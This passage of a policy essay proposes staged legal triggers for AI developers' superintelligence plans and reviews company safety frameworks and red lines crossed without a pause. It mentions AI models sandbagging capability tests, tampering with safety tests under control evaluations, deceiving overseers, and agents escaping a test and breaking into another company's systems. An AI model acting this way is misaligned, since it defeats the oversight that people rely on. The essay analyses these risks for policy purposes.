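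Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine two triggers, keeping compute as the primary one and using a broad set of capability tests to adjust it. When a model matches the previous best with less compute, the regulator lowers the compute threshold. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP did as well as an earlier one trained with 10^26, a threshold meant to catch that level of ability would fall by half. This avoids the tests' main weakness, because they don't need to identify a specific danger. But if a model deliberately underperformed on the tests, the threshold would stay too high.

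### A plan in stages

The ratings and the arithmetic both suggest using different triggers for different duties. The idea dates back to the first company frameworks. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* credits METR and its advisers with the first version, in early 2023, and describes a series of escalating thresholds, each requiring stronger security or safety measures. The surveyed experts also generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

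Applied to a superintelligence plan, an early and crude trigger would require a draft, and later ones would require proof that it works. With the triggers discussed so far, the design might look like this:

| Stage | Any one of these sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A model above 10^25 FLOP; $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Write a plan and keep it up to date |
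| Full plan | High cyber ability; help for novices in biology that nobody can rule out; AI leading 10 percent of research | Complete the plan, submit it to outside review, and start the slow work, such as securing the weights |
| Proof | Critical cyber ability; a doubling of AI progress that nobody can rule out | Show on current models that the measures work, and stop where they don't |

Proof at the last stage requires practical tests. Evaluators could start an unauthorised training run without telling the staff and time how long it takes someone to notice. They could instruct a model to tamper with a safety test while its overseers try to catch it, or hire a team to try to steal dummy weights. Passing these tests would not prove that the same measures would hold against superintelligence, but a plan that fails against today's models has little chance against better ones.

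At OpenAI, GPT-4 would have triggered the first stage in March 2023, ChatGPT agent the second in July 2025, and the company's doubts about Astra the third in August 2026. OpenAI would have had about 28 months to draft the plan and another 13 to complete it. In reality, it was still rewriting its framework when Astra arrived.

A draft that old would need regular revision. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a schedule for a different setting, a single AI project run by the US government. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed capability or effective compute had grown by a set amount. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. She notes that OpenAI's framework called for testing at every doubling of effective compute,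 Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, those steps would come about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months. She also wants a large buffer between the capabilities a team must report and those that would pause the project.

Parts of such a system already exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) identifies the closest Chinese example as a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Under that framework, crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can restrict further development or release. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a plan, because it commits developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached,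 and to estimate when they might pass the highest. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A European regulator that wanted a superintelligence plan could start by asking what the developer intends to do when it reaches the highest tier.

OpenAI also favours phasing duties in, but its blueprint includes a default that could weaken a later stage. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, without letting CAISI block them. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. This protects companies from a slow agency, but if the same default applied to the proof stage, developers could release models without a completed review because the reviewer was underfunded. For that stage, it would be safer to hold back the most capable model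 until the review is finished and to let the developer pay into a common fund for more reviewers.

A bigger problem for the design is how quickly the triggers can follow one another. The last three in the dated table fired within about six months of one another, so a developer could reach the proof stage with half its plan unwritten. The law would have to cover this case. The simplest rule is that the later deadline replaces the earlier one and the developer may not use its newest model for AI research until it has caught up. Amodei's waiting period would fit here.

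### Stopping points that nobody stopped at

The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises an objection to all such schemes. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to stop development if an AI deceived people or feigned good behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI has since done, or nearly done, all of these things, and development has continued. The essay argues that companies should now act as if they had made this commitment, pausing until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and then putting them in place.

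*Smokey, This is not 'Nam* finds the same pattern in later lists of red lines. AI gains a capability, companies deploy it, and people argue about whether it crosses a red line. For example, giving AI free access to the internet was once a common red line and is now a product feature.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The second essay treats self-replication as a threshold crossed long ago, partly because Opus 4.6 had outgrown Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy. But this shows that the tests had become too easy, and the model could still be far from surviving on its own. The imaginary list from 2020 is also being judged in hindsight. Anyone writing it then would have known very little about language models, and "some ability to act as an agent" now describes ordinary office software, so it is reasonable to drop such a bad threshold after learning more.

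But a company will say much the same thing whether it has learned something or found an excuse. At least one item on the list has also held up. OpenAI's agents escaped a real test and broke into another company's systems, which is much worse than a toy example.

The main reply is that some thresholds did bring real safeguards. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 before it was sure they were necessary, and OpenAI accepted extra monitoring costs and delays for Astra. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also says that a voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal of these policies. They were meant to create agreement about the risks and, if there was political will, give lawmakers a minimum standard to build on.

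That answers the claim that thresholds do nothing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Karnofsky's if-then commitments included stopping. Companies mostly kept the promises that were moderately burdensome, and Anthropic withdrew the one that could have been the most burdensome before having to keep it.

xAI avoided an even cheaper one. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. This was well over xAI's own threshold, but the company said that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. Model Republic replies that losing control is, if anything, a greater risk with a model that acts as an agent.

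The nearest thing to a stop so far came in November 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that, besides delaying its next training run, Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Neither step is among those its policy ties to the doubling threshold, and the company could reverse both at any time.

This record is fairly encouraging for the first two stages of a planning duty, which require little of developers, but discouraging for the third, where a developer might have to stop. One participant in the discussion of the second essay worries that every limit people set and then ignore weakens the next one. If that is right, a law with an unenforced proof stage could do more harm than one that only required a plan.

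The retroactive idea suggests a way to make it harder for developers to quietly weaken their conditions for stopping. Each plan could include a dated list of the test results that would make the developer stop. The developer could change the list later, but it would have to publish the old condition next to the new one and state whether its current models meet the old one. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have replaced its AI research threshold in February 2026, but it would have had to tell the public whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior researcher.
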